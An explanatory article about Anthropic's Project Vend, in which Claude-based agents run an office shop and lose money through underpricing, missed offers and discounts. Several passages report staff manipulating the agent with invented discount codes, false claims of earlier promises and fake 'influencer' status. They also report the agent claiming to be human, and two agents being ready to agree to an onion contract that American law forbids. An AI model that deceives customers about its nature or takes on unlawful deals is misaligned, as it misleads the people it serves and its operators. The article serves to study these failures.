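# Business mistakes by the Claude-run office shop in Anthropic's Project Vend

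## How the shop worked and who ran it

Project Vend is an experiment in which an AI model runs a small shop for office staff. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, began it with Andon Labs in its San Francisco office in spring 2025. Andon Labs tests how AI systems behave when they work on their own for long periods. The model chooses what to sell, sets the prices and deals with customers, while people carry the boxes.

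The shopkeeper, called Claudius, is an AI agent, which is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model reads new input, chooses an action such as searching the web or replying to a customer, receives the result and chooses the next action. Axel Backlund, who founded Andon with Lukas Petersson, said in *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that they wanted a name to distinguish this long-running shopkeeper from the Claude that people chat with. The name has stayed the same as newer models have replaced older ones.

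In phase one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month and lost money. The full account is in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Phase two used newer models, better tools and two more agents. Weeks at a loss became rare, according to the follow-up report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), though staff could still trick Claudius into bad decisions.

### The premises and the customers

The first shop was a small refrigerator in the office lunchroom, with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Customers could also pay through Venmo, an American payment app. A host of the podcast Latent Space who saw the shop in June 2025 remembered a security camera meant to make sure people paid.

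Customers used Slack, the messaging service Anthropic's staff use at work, to ask Claudius for products and report delays. Andon had not planned for these conversations to matter much. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview with the two founders, Backlund recalled expecting an agent that would study the sales figures, reorder the snacks that sold and try out new ones. Instead, people asked it for strange specialty items, and Andon learned most of what it did from those conversations.

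The Slack channel also let customers argue with Claudius over any price, which they could not do with an ordinary vending machine. These customers worked for Anthropic, which had trained the model, and the company reports that they tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they had the chance. In the 2025 interview, Andon's founders disagreed about how much this limits what can be learned from the shop. Petersson thought a shop in an AI company was probably less realistic than a simulation, since customers who did not know that an AI ran the machine would cause far less mischief. Backlund answered that people will try to mess with any AI agent they can chat with, wherever it is.

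Andon built the first version in about three days. It reused almost all the code from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business it had released in February 2025 to compare AI models, and replaced the simulated parts, such as sales. Backlund later regretted some of the shortcuts because the agent was hard to restart. The founders needed somewhere to put the machine and feared vandalism in a public place, so they pitched the idea to Anthropic, for which they already did safety testing.

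Both companies wanted information more than income. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model can keep working for days or weeks without a person stepping in. How long a model can do this limits its usefulness in the economy. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes the company's aim as deploying AI-run organisations to expose safety problems before those problems can do widespread harm.

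### Instructions and tools in phase one

Claudius's instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine, whose task was to make a profit by stocking popular products bought from wholesalers. It had a starting balance and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below $0. The machine held about 10 products per slot and the storeroom about 30 of each product, and Claudius was not to order much more than that. People at Andon charged by the hour for physical work but answered questions for free. The instructions ended with a request to be concise. Anthropic published them with placeholders for the starting balance and hourly rate. The mention of slots is probably left over from the simulation, since the actual shop was a fridge with baskets. Anthropic also told Claudius that it could sell more unusual things than office snacks.

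It had five tools to work with:

- A web search tool let it look for products and suppliers.
- An email tool let it ask Andon for physical help and write to wholesalers. The tool could not send real emails and existed only for the experiment.
- Note-keeping tools let it save information, such as the shop's balance and projected cash flow, and read it again later.
- Slack let it talk with customers.
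- A connection to the checkout system let it change prices.

Claudius needed notes because a language model does not build up experience as a human shopkeeper would. Each time it acts, it works from the text the program gives it, and the amount of text is limited. Engineers call this limit the context window. A month of Slack threads, emails, search results and price changes would have overflowed it. In the first Vending-Bench, Andon handled this with a sliding window, which dropped the oldest text as new text came in. If the shop kept that arrangement along with the rest of the code, Claudius would eventually lose a promise to a customer or the lesson of a bad sale unless it had written it down and thought to look it up. Anthropic counted learning and memory among the substantial difficulties of phase one.

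Notes and tools are part of the scaffolding, which is everything around the model that helps it do the job, including instructions, records and required procedures. Anthropic blamed too little scaffolding for many of the mistakes in phase one. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon had deliberately kept the simulation's scaffolding light because it thought a generally intelligent model should not need specialised scaffolding. Someone who only wanted a profitable shop would have built it differently. Petersson suggested having the agent lock in orders that had already proved profitable, repeat them automatically, and keep only a few slots for experiments.

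### What Claudius decided and what people did

Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder or drop a product, and how to answer customers. Andon employees came to the office from time to time to fill the fridge.

Andon also acted as the wholesaler when Claudius wrote to wholesalers to buy stock, but Claudius did not know this. Its operators had also told Claudius that it was communicating by email when it was in fact on Slack. In its account of an episode on 31 March and 1 April 2025, when Claudius claimed to be human, Anthropic concedes that parts of the set-up were "somewhat deceptive", but it does not know what set off the episode.

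People controlled the real money. Customers' payments appeared in Claudius's "bank account", an entry in Andon's database, and Andon's staff reviewed any large purchase before it went through. Backlund described them as lenient, but said they would step in if, for example, someone had talked the agent into buying a titanium cube for $6,000. An incident that Petersson described to The Cognitive Revolution shows why human review was useful. An agent in one of Andon's real deployments had roughly $1,600 in its account and tried to buy five items at about $500 each. When the system rejected the order for lack of funds, the agent bought three and was left with about $100.

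In phase two, Anthropic gave Claudius a web browser but no way to pay, so that it still had to go through a person before buying anything. By 2026 this restriction had loosened. Backlund told Latent Space that the agents could order from sites such as Amazon by operating the web page themselves.

Anthropic wrote in December 2025 that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, partly for deliveries and shelf-stacking and partly to get them out of trouble with customers. The press account *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), however, describes the premise as an agent running a business "with no human input".

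### What went well and badly in phase one

Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. It followed a customer's suggestion to accept pre-orders for special items and announced a "Custom Concierge" service on Slack. Staff tried to get it to order sensitive goods and explain how to make harmful substances, but it refused.

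Its failures as a shopkeeper outweighed this. In the course of about a month, Claudius

- sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them;
- passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sells online for $15;
- raised a price in response to high demand only once, and went on charging $3.00 for a drink that employees could take free from a fridge next to the shop;
- gave discount codes, and sometimes the goods themselves, to customers who pressed for them;
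- announced an end to discount codes and was offering them again within days;
- told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist.

Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but thought better scaffolding and more capable models could correct most of these faults.

### From phase one to 2026

The main events, in order:

- Spring 2025: phase one ran for about a month and was under way by 31 March. Petersson, speaking from memory a year later, gave the model as Sonnet 3.5; Anthropic's report has Sonnet 3.7.
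- 27 June 2025: Anthropic published its first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Andon had by then already given Claudius more advanced tools.
- Summer 2025: Anthropic and Andon prepared to add a second agent, Seymour Cash, as "CEO" over Claudius. The staff vote on its name had taken place by August, when the founders told a story from it in their podcast interview.
- Second half of 2025: Claudius moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later to Sonnet 4.5. A third agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise. San Francisco got a second machine, and new shops opened in Anthropic's New York and London offices.
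- Late in phase two: Anthropic handed Claudius to reporters in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, who tried to break both the phase-one and the phase-two versions. Attempts by Anthropic's own staff had slowed down by then, and the company wanted a hostile setting that it did not control.
- 18 December 2025: Anthropic published its report on phase two, which appears to be its last on the shop so far.

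Claudius's new tools in phase two included a customer relationship management system, a database of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. Its inventory records now showed what it had paid for each item. It could also create payment links to collect money before ordering, send out feedback forms, and set itself reminders. Anthropic required it to research price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic did not train a model specifically to run a shop, and it added no new defences against manipulation.

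Andon also changed how the agent ran. In phase one, a single Claudius had to switch between perhaps ten Slack conversations, each about a different order. The later version ran a parallel branch for each conversation, so each branch's context window held mostly relevant text, while all the branches shared some memory. Customers still felt they were talking to one shopkeeper. Andon also added a memory of individual customers, partly because Claudius had become a running joke in the office and was more fun to deal with if it remembered people.

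Anthropic and Andon kept changing the system throughout, so Anthropic cautions that there is no completely clean line between the phases. Phase two differs from phase one in its models, tools, procedures and number of agents. The customers were changing too, as Anthropic notes that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. It is therefore hard to tell from the sales record alone which of these changes caused any improvement in phase two.

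Most of the evidence for 2026 comes from Andon's founders, who have an interest in the shop's success. They told Latent Space that Claudius was running on the latest Sonnet model and that the San Francisco shop had grown from a mini-fridge to a set of shelves. Andon had also designed a newer machine with drawers for custom orders, which nobody had foreseen. They said Seymour Cash had moved to new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius handled the daily requests and was less likely to quote prices that were too low. Petersson said most of the leading AI companies had their own machine running a copy of Claudius.

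In June 2026 Petersson told the business magazine Fortune that after six months the shop was doing so well that it became a bit boring, and said that after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article gives no sales figures to support this. It describes a trial in which about 25 Fortune journalists used another Andon agent, Vendo, to buy supplies for a conference. Dozens of requests came in at once, Vendo lost track of several orders, and the goods arrived only just in time. Petersson accepted that the agents work best with a single task and in simple businesses. Andon's larger venture, a San Francisco store managed by a Claude-based agent named Luna, had $60,000 left of its initial $100,000 by September 2026, according to a reporter's account excerpted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

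## Metal cubes and other goods priced below cost

A line of novelty metal cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value during phase one. An Anthropic employee had jokingly asked Claudius for a cube of tungsten, a metal more than twice as dense as steel. In *What Is Claude?*, the New Yorker writer Lewis-Kraus describes the customer as an engineer who wanted a one-inch cube, and says the demand that followed was near-universal. Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that the sheer number of people buying cubes from an AI-run fridge became part of the joke. Claudius treated the orders as a new line of business, which it called "specialty metal items".

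Claudius then ordered about 40 cubes and sold most of them at a loss, according to TIME. Anthropic's published chart of the shop's net value covers 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*. In AI Weirdness' *When a chatbot runs your store*, the blogger Janelle Shane reads the chart as a decline from $1,000 to $850, a slow recovery to $900, and a sharp drop to $750 when Claudius ordered the cubes. That last drop is 17%, which matches the figure Lewis-Kraus gives for a single day in April, and it accounts for most of what the shop lost over the month.

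Lewis-Kraus attributes the drop to an accidental fire sale of cubes. Anthropic says Claudius bought a large number of cubes that it was going to sell for less than it had paid. Buying stock doesn't reduce a shop's net worth if the stock is valued at what the shop paid for it. A fall on the day of purchase therefore suggests either that Anthropic valued the cubes at their low selling price or that Claudius sold many of them straight away. Anthropic did not explain how it valued unsold stock or publish what Claudius paid and charged for each cube. Spread over 40 cubes, $150 is less than $4 each. Anthropic later called the loss on the cubes substantial, so the fall on that one day may not include all of it.

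### Whether to stock the cubes at all

Claudius made two decisions here: to sell cubes, and to sell them at those prices. Only the pricing was clearly wrong.

There are some reasons to doubt the decision to stock the metal cubes. The original request was a joke, and office jokes wear off. A tungsten cube lasts more or less forever, so a customer who has one has little reason to buy another, whereas someone who finishes a drink may want another the next day. An order of 40 also somewhat exceeded the storeroom limit of about 30 in Claudius's instructions.

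People do pay full price for metal cubes. Hume (2019), in *My Tungsten Cube*, describes hesitating for a long time before spending $130 on a 1.5-inch, one-kilogram cube, then counting it among the best of several months' purchases. Hume thought it was easily worth $2 a month over at least five years of fidgeting. Anthropic's staff seem to have liked their cubes too. They used them as paperweights, and Lewis-Kraus heard that the cubes sat on almost all the desks. Anthropic lists the cube trend among the things Claudius did well, as an example of adapting to customers, and describes the cubes as potentially high-margin goods.

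Petersson told Latent Space that Andon wanted Claudius to act like an entrepreneur with its own business. If someone asked it to stock a new product, it might say that it would if five other people wanted it too. The cubes would also have met that standard, since far more than five people wanted them.

Customers wanted the cubes at prices below cost, and some paid even less because Claudius had handed out discount codes, so the cubes' popularity does not show that anyone would have paid enough for the shop to make money. Later events are better evidence. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, from November 2025, still lists tungsten cubes among the goods in Anthropic's office machines, and by then Claudius had much stricter pricing procedures. Some types of cube were selling at a profit by the end of phase two. Stocking them was therefore reasonable, but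 buying 40 at once was a risk that Claudius could have avoided by collecting payment first.

### Quoting without research

Trying to meet demand for metal cubes, Claudius quoted customers prices without looking up what the cubes would cost. It had a web search tool and used it well when someone asked where to find an unusual product, but nothing in the set-up required it to search before quoting a price.

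Guessing at prices can lose a shop money even if the guesses are too high as often as they are too low, because customers choose which quotes to accept. Suppose an item costs the shop $50 and people can buy it elsewhere for $60. If Claudius quotes $40 half the time and $80 half the time, its average quote is $60, which is above cost. But customers accept only the $40 quotes, so the shop loses $10 on every sale. A shop that guesses has to guess high on average just to break even, and Claudius tended to guess low.

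Customers who look for mistakes make underpricing worse. Anthropic reports that in phase two, staff tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below market value. Gold has a public price and is easy to resell, so a customer who bought a bar below that price could resell it at a profit. Anthropic does not report whether anyone succeeded.

Petersson attributed the habit to the early models' training as assistants. Claudius did what people asked it to do. If the aim is to please the person asking, a quick, friendly price is a good answer, and looking up the cost first only delays it.

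### How to work out a price

A shopkeeper who orders goods on request can avoid these losses with a short routine:

1. Find a supplier that has the item, and note its price and delivery time.
2. Add the cost of delivery and of any labour, including the time for which Andon bills when someone receives and shelves a parcel.
3. Work out a price that leaves the intended margin.
4. Give the customer the price and a realistic date, and take payment.
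5. Order the item.

Margin is price minus cost, as a share of the price. Rearranged, this gives the price to charge:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

In phase two, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to price anything below a 50% margin, which meant charging at least twice the cost. A 50% margin is easy to confuse with adding 50% to the cost, which gives a margin of only a third.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A supplier sells a tungsten cube for $40. Delivery costs $6, and someone at Andon spends ten minutes on it at $24 an hour, which adds $4 and brings the full cost to $50. The table compares four prices that Claudius might quote.

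| How Claudius sets the price | Price | Profit per cube | Margin | Profit on 40 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses without research | $35 | −$15 | −43% | −$600 |
| Adds $5 to the supplier's price and forgets delivery and labour | $45 | −$5 | −11% | −$200 |
| Adds 50% to the full cost | $75 | $25 | 33% | $1,000 |
| Doubles the full cost | $100 | $50 | 50% | $2,000 |

A quote of $45 is above the supplier's price but below the full cost of a cube, so it loses money. The last column assumes that Claudius sells 40 cubes at every price, which is unlikely. But if only ten people paid $100, the shop would still make $500, and it would have to buy only ten cubes. Claudius can find out how many people will pay that price without risking its own money by asking for payment before it orders.

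Competition limits what the shop can charge, since anyone at Anthropic could order a cube online. Claudius can charge double what it paid and still find buyers only if it buys cheaply enough, so researching suppliers can help a great deal. Hume later bought a three-kilogram tungsten sphere from a specialist supplier on Alibaba, a Chinese wholesale marketplace, for not much more than half of what Amazon charged for a similar one, though the sphere took a while to arrive. A shop that bought at that price and charged the Amazon price would have a margin of nearly 50% before delivery and labour.

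### What Anthropic and Andon changed

In phase two, Anthropic and Andon made four changes that bear on pricing, and each one deals with a different part of the routine.

The inventory system now always showed Claudius what it had paid for each item. This is the most direct remedy for the mistake with the bulk order, when Claudius sold cubes it already owned for less than they had cost. In phase one, it would have had to find the purchase price in its notes or in whatever remained of its earlier messages. But the system can't show a purchase price when a customer asks for something new, because the shop hasn't bought it yet.

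Claudius got a web browser for sourcing new products, which let it open sellers' pages, check prices and delivery details, and compare suppliers in more depth than a simple search allowed.

Anthropic added payment links, which collect the money before Claudius orders, to protect Claudius from dishonest customers, such as people who request an expensive item and then do not pay. The links also help distinguish jokes from real orders, since few people will pay in advance for something they do not want. And because the customer's payment covers a special order, the shop does not have to use its own funds, which reduces the need for budgeting. The models budgeted badly. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that a model with $1,000 tended to spend all of it at once and had no notion of saving some for later.

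Payment in advance doesn't fix a bad price, however. If a customer pays $35 up front for the $50 cube in the example, the shop is still $15 short when it orders. The people who checked Claudius's purchase requests could stop it from spending too much, but someone who approves a purchase at a sensible cost may not know what Claudius has promised to charge for it.

The remaining change was a rule in Claudius's instructions to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes, and says the better research tools also helped a lot. It compares the rule to bureaucracy in a human company, where checklists preserve the lessons of earlier mistakes for employees who were not there at the time. The comparison fits Claudius, which had trouble remembering its own mistakes. In phase one it could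 make a loss on one cube and quote the same price for the next. Under the new rule it did not have to remember the loss, because it had to look up the cost each time.

The shop agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.0, once announced a "Happy Hour" in which everything cost $1, including special orders. Andon Labs does not say whether this happened at Anthropic or at one of its other deployments. The agent offered one customer three tungsten cubes for $3 and a Tesla Cybertruck for another dollar. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon that it had taken $40 in revenue for goods that would cost about $493,345. It asked for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. The agent could estimate its costs and recognised the problem once it did, but it had already made the offers, which supports the idea that the timing of the cost check matters.

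The same episode shows that a newer model achieved little without such a procedure. In the same August 2025 report, Andon lists over-optimistic price estimates as a common mistake among all its agents. Andon found that reminding an agent of its profit goal and asking it to consider whether a plan was feasible helped keep it on track. But a person has to notice the problem and send the reminder, whereas a required check applies to every request.

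Anthropic did not publish figures on how often Claudius quoted prices below cost before and after the rule. Its ranking of the changes has some value as the judgement of people who watched the shop closely, but nobody tested the rule separately from the other changes.

### Higher prices and longer waits

The required check made prices higher and delivery estimates longer. Anthropic regards this as an improvement because the earlier quotes had been unrealistic. For example, a quote of "$35, by Friday" is unrealistic if the product costs $50 and takes two weeks to deliver.

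Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous behaviour, showed CBS News a Slack message from a colleague asking why they had just spent $15 on 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a chewy sweet. By then Claudius was setting prices by negotiating with Seymour Cash. One complaint does not show that prices were generally too high, and what the shop paid for the sweets is unknown. But a shop can also charge too much, the opposite of Claudius's mistake with the cubes, and a minimum margin makes this more likely if it ignores what other shops charge.

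### Cubes at a profit, hats at a loss

By the end of phase two, the shop was making money on some, but not all, types of tungsten cube. Anthropic credits Clothius, the agent for custom merchandise, and says the task became much easier after Andon bought a laser etching machine, which let it put logos on the cubes itself.

In-house engraving probably helped for two reasons. The shop no longer had to pay an outside firm, so each cube cost less. An engraved cube is also harder to compare with a plain one on Amazon, which makes it easier to charge more. Anthropic does not say who paid for the machine. If Andon did and did not charge the shop for it, the profit on each cube looks better than it would for a business that had to buy its own equipment. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the cubes became profitable after the purchase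 but omits that some types did not.

Clothius sold hats branded with the shop's name, "Vendings and Stuff", very cheaply, and Anthropic says it is not entirely sure why. The Decoder reads Anthropic's chart of the best-selling products as showing a loss of about 50% on each hat. If the chart measures margin as a share of the sale price, as is usual, a hat that sold for $10 would have cost the shop $15. Anthropic does not suggest that the shop meant to sell the hats at a loss as advertising, as companies sometimes do.

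The hats weaken the view that better cost information was enough. The information may not have reached Clothius, which had its own tools for designing and ordering merchandise. Anthropic describes the cost display and the required check as changes for Claudius. Or Clothius may have known the cost and set a low price anyway. Seymour Cash's minimum margin evidently did not prevent the low price. The Decoder puts the margin on the stress ball, the shop's most popular custom product, at over 40%, so even that product probably fell short of the 50% Seymour Cash had demanded.

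Backlund told Latent Space in 2026 that Claudius, on a newer Sonnet model, less often quoted prices that were too low and so had less need of a strict CEO to watch over it, but he gave no figures. Petersson thought that newer models in general behaved less like assistants who carry out every request. He connected the change with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Anthropic had suggested in its first report that this method could train a model specifically for business, rewarding sound decisions and discouraging the sale of "heavy metals at a loss", but it had not done so by the end of phase two. If Backlund is right about the improvement, some of it may have come from training unrelated to running a shop.

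## Choosing stock and answering profitable offers

Besides underpricing goods, Claudius passed up a profitable sale. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which Americans can buy online for $15. According to Anthropic, Claudius replied only that it would "keep [the user's] request in mind for future inventory decisions".

### Six cans for $100

The shop passed up a profit of $85 before delivery and labour. If, for example, shipping had cost $12 and Andon had charged $4 for receiving the parcel, the shop would have kept $69. That is a lot from one customer for a business that began with about $1,000, and nearly half of what the shop lost on the day Claudius bought the metal cubes.

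A competent shopkeeper would have accepted the $100 offer for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, subject to a quick check of the price, shipping cost and delivery date. They would have asked for the money first and ordered a single six-pack after receiving it. If the offer had been a joke, the shop would have lost only the time spent searching the web. After the sale, the shopkeeper could have asked whether anyone else wanted Irn-Bru at a more ordinary price.

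A scrupulous shopkeeper might have hesitated to take $100 from someone who perhaps didn't know the drink's usual price. They could have told the customer that price and suggested $60, which would still have left the shop $29.

Anthropic and Andon blame many of Claudius's bad deals on the model's training as an assistant, which made it too quick to say yes. That explanation doesn't fit this case well, because Claudius put off a customer's request. Its answer suggests that it took the message as advice about what to stock. A noncommittal reply to such advice is reasonable, and Petersson wanted something close to that: he wanted Claudius to stock a new product only if several other people asked for it too. But if one customer will pay several times the cost of a whole order, Claudius can fill it profitably without demand from anyone else. Anthropic published only a few words of the exchange,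 so this reading is a guess.

Anthropic also says that Claudius failed to take advantage of "many lucrative opportunities", but this is the only one it describes. The number and value of the others are unknown.

### Drinks, fruit and potatoes

Claudius handled the routine part of stock-keeping adequately. It kept track of what the shop had and ordered more when a product ran low.

Claudius's decision to sell Coke Zero for $3.00 is harder to defend, since the employee fridge next to the shop held the same drink for free. Claudius may not have known this at first because it could not see the room, though it could have asked Andon's staff to look. But it kept selling the drink even after a customer pointed this out. Cutting the price would hardly have helped when employees could get the drink for nothing. The remedy was to stop ordering Coke Zero and stock something the fridge lacked. This required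 no calculation, though the mistake probably cost little, since a full slot of ten cans would have brought in only $30.

Claudius raised a price because of high demand only once, when it increased Sumo Citrus, a brand of large, easily peeled mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95. The shop would have had to sell 189 of them at the extra 45 cents to make up the $85 it missed on the Irn-Bru. Anthropic criticizes Claudius for not raising prices this way more often, but this criticism seems weaker than the others. A shop that can restock quickly at the same cost can meet high demand by ordering more, and its regular customers may resent a price rise. Raising the price makes most sense when a product keeps selling out between deliveries, and Anthropic does not report how often that happened.

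Lewis-Kraus first saw the shop in May 2025, a few weeks after the period that Anthropic's phase-one chart covers. The fridge held Japanese cider and a bag of mouldy russet potatoes. The baskets on top held Tim Tams, an Australian chocolate biscuit, only some of the time. Someone may have ordered the potatoes and never collected them, or Claudius may have thought office workers would buy raw potatoes.

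### Why special orders took over

Andon's founders had expected Claudius to spend most of its time on ordinary snacks, comparing sales and testing new products. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that a simple program could do this passably by checking what sold well and sending an email to reorder it. He thought an agent could do better by following sales over longer periods, building relationships with suppliers, negotiating lower prices and eventually opening more machines.

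Backlund told Latent Space that customers placed special orders instead, and that the shop got a Venmo account so they could pay. The model's training also inclined it toward special orders, because an assistant is good at replying to messages, and nobody messages a shopkeeper to ask for a review of last month's sales.

The office probably also affected what the shop could sell. Lewis-Kraus describes the shop's fridge as standing next to a beverage buffet, and the Coke Zero episode illustrates how hard it is to sell ordinary drinks there. The shop would have more to offer by stocking things the office did not provide. Sales tests would also have been less informative than the founders hoped, because a slot held only about ten items. If one snack sells six in a week and another sells four, the difference may well be chance.

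Special orders were therefore a sensible business for this shop, which makes its answer to the Irn-Bru offer look worse. The customer wanted a particular imported product, had named a price, and only needed someone to get it.

### The Custom Concierge

The "Custom Concierge", a pre-order service that a customer suggested in phase one, let Claudius judge demand by counting orders in advance instead of guessing how many people would buy a product once it arrived.

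Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of a video about the project, goes through an order for Swedish sweets:

1. The customer asks for the sweets on Slack.
2. Claudius searches for them, emails wholesalers to find a source and a cost, and sets a price.
3. The customer agrees, and Claudius places the order.
4. The wholesaler ships the sweets, and Claudius asks Andon for physical help.
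5. Andon's staff collect the parcel, take it to the office and load it into the machine.
6. Claudius tells the customer that the sweets are ready, and the customer picks them up and pays.

In this account, the customer pays last. This kind of pre-order shows Claudius that someone wants the product, but the shop still buys it with its own money and is left with the goods if the customer loses interest. The payment links in phase two removed that risk by letting the shop collect payment before ordering.

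Anthropic lists the service among Claudius's successes in adapting to customers, and that seems fair. But a customer suggested it, as a customer had suggested selling metal cubes. Anthropic wrote in June 2025 that it hoped to push Claudius towards identifying its own opportunities to improve and to grow the business, but did not return to that hope in its December report. The nearest example is the mystery box that Seymour Cash was planning to sell in 2026, for which the founders gave no sales figures. Choosing stock without customers' requests may still be difficult for these agents. Slashdot used the headline "No Customers, Nothing Useful, And Losing Money Fast" for its September 2026 item on Andon's separate San Francisco store.

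### Records and supplier research in phase two

Anthropic's first report had already proposed the customer database that Claudius got in phase two. Claudius had promised to keep the Irn-Bru request "in mind", but unless it had written the request down, it would have had nothing to consult later. With the database, it could find the request weeks later, see whether anyone else had asked for the same drink, and write back. Petersson's idea of waiting for five other people depends on a record like this, because they may well ask in separate Slack conversations.

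However, Claudius cannot tell from a record alone that an offer is good. It has to compare what the customer will pay with what the product costs. Anthropic came closer to solving this problem when it required Claudius to do research before answering a request for a new product. If Claudius had looked up Irn-Bru before replying, it would have seen the $15 price alongside the customer's $100 offer. But Anthropic introduced the procedure to stop low quotes and over-optimistic delivery times, and it helps with a generous offer only if Claudius recognises the message as a request to buy something.

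Anthropic reports that Claudius became much better at serving customers who acted in good faith. It reliably found the items they wanted, set reasonable prices that left a margin, and completed the sales. Claudius had been good at finding suppliers from the start, so it probably improved more at pricing and completing sales, though the web browser also helped it compare suppliers.

### Clothius and the merchandise

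Petersson told Latent Space that merchandise had by then become one of the most common kinds of request. So Andon added an agent called Clothius, which made custom T-shirts, hats, socks and other goods.

The popular stress ball carried Anthropic's branding, and Lewis-Kraus's article suggests one reason such products sold. Anthropic was so concerned about secrecy that it banned nearly all branded merchandise, which employees of other technology companies tend to feel entitled to. People who could not get a company T-shirt elsewhere had a good reason to ask the shop for one. Anthropic does not explain how Clothius's products fitted with the ban.

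According to Anthropic, many of the products made a decent profit, with the shop's own branded hats as the main exception. The company considers Clothius a more successful addition than Seymour Cash, partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, with Clothius handling designs while Claudius could concentrate on food and drinks. The separation probably helped, but Clothius also took over a line of business that already had eager customers. The customers decided what they wanted, and Clothius had to design, price and order it. Its profits are better evidence that an agent can fill custom orders than that it can choose what a shop should sell.

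Anthropic published a chart of the 15 products that sold the most units across all the machines, with the profit margin on each. The loss on the hats shows that popular products were not always profitable, and Anthropic joked that the business was expanding abroad before it could reliably make money on even its most in-demand items. The chart also leaves out most of what made the shop unusual, because it excludes products ordered only once, however profitable, and sales that Claudius failed to make.

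### Whether Claudius still misses good offers

Neither Anthropic nor Andon has published evidence that missed offers became rarer. The phase-two report gives no count of them and no example of Claudius accepting an unusually generous offer. The shop's results improved, but selling fewer things at a loss could explain that.

Missed offers are also easy to overlook. The loss appears in the accounts when Claudius sells a cube below cost, but if it puts off a customer with $100 to spend, the only record is a Slack conversation. Backlund told Latent Space that Andon's staff skim the logs and sometimes have models read them, and that they probably miss some things. The targets that Seymour Cash could set didn't account for missed offers either. Anthropic's examples are to sell 100 items in a week and to make no sale at a loss, and Claudius could meet both while ignoring every offer like the one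 for Irn-Bru.

Anthropic reports that in phase two, Claudius and Seymour Cash were both ready to agree to an onion contract that American law forbids. They took up a customer's unusual idea, but they did not examine it first.

Petersson's impression that newer models behave less like assistants also doesn't settle the question. A model that turns down more requests will give less away, but it still has to recognise the rare request it should accept at once.

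Anthropic could test this easily. Every few weeks, an employee could offer Claudius several times the online price for some product and record what it did. The company could make the same offers to the phase-one version, which it was still running for Wall Street Journal reporters late in phase two. Neither company has reported such a test.

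## Discounts, free items and the AI manager meant to stop them

Claudius set some prices too low and also let customers talk it into discounts. In phase one it gave out numerous discount codes over Slack, then let many other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted them. Anthropic reports that it also gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and the company's researchers told TIME that this happened frequently.

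### How customers got their discounts

Appeals to fairness often worked on Claudius. Troy gave TIME the example of a customer complaining that a colleague had a discount code and they did not. Once Claudius had issued one code, anyone without it could truthfully make this complaint. Claudius could have treated everyone equally by withdrawing the code, but too often it gave the customer a discount too.

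Customers also made up discount codes. Lewis-Kraus writes that Claudius accepted them, and that one worker got 100% off. Graham told CBS News that someone on his team had tricked Claudius out of $200 by saying it had earlier committed to a discount. Both tricks worked partly because Claudius kept poor records. With a list of valid codes and a log of its promises, it could have checked both kinds of claim without judging whether the customer was honest.

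In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed by Learning Library, an employee recalls convincing Claudius that they were the company's "preeminent legal influencer". Claudius created a code that gave the employee's followers 10% off. When someone mentioned the code while buying something expensive, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube. Colleagues then claimed to be influencers too, or found other ways to get coupons. According to the video, Claudius probably went into the red after this.

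Many shops pay people who send them customers, but the payment has to come out of the profit on the sale. Suppose the shop sold the expensive item for $100 after buying it for $60. The 10% discount cuts the profit from $40 to $30, and a free cube that cost the shop $50 turns that profit into a $20 loss.

### A 25% discount for nearly every customer

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. Most shops can afford a staff discount because staff are a small share of their customers. An employee questioned the offer, saying that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". If that figure was right, almost every customer could have bought at 75% of the listed price.

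The effect of a discount on profit is simple to calculate:

profit per item = listed price × (margin − discount)

With a 25% discount, the shop therefore loses money on any item with a margin under 25%. The table shows this for an item listed at $10, which an employee would buy for $7.50.

| Cost to the shop | Margin at full price | Profit at full price | Profit after 25% off |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.00 | 10% | $1.00 | −$1.50 |
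| $8.00 | 20% | $2.00 | −$0.50 |
| $7.50 | 25% | $2.50 | $0.00 |
| $6.00 | 40% | $4.00 | $1.50 |
| $5.00 | 50% | $5.00 | $2.50 |

A 25% discount can pay for itself if it brings in enough extra sales. But with a 40% margin, the shop would have to sell about 2.7 times as many items to make the same profit, which is a lot to expect from one office. With a margin under 25%, the shop loses money on each discounted item, so extra sales add to the loss.

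Claudius could have kept the discount and raised its listed prices to make up for it. With a 25% discount, it would have had to list an item at $13.33 to collect $10. Employees would then have paid the same as without the discount, and the shop would have been no worse off. But Claudius rarely raised prices. Its one increase for high demand was on Sumo Citrus, and an employee using the discount would still have paid $2.21 for one, less than the old full price.

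### The end of discount codes, for a few days

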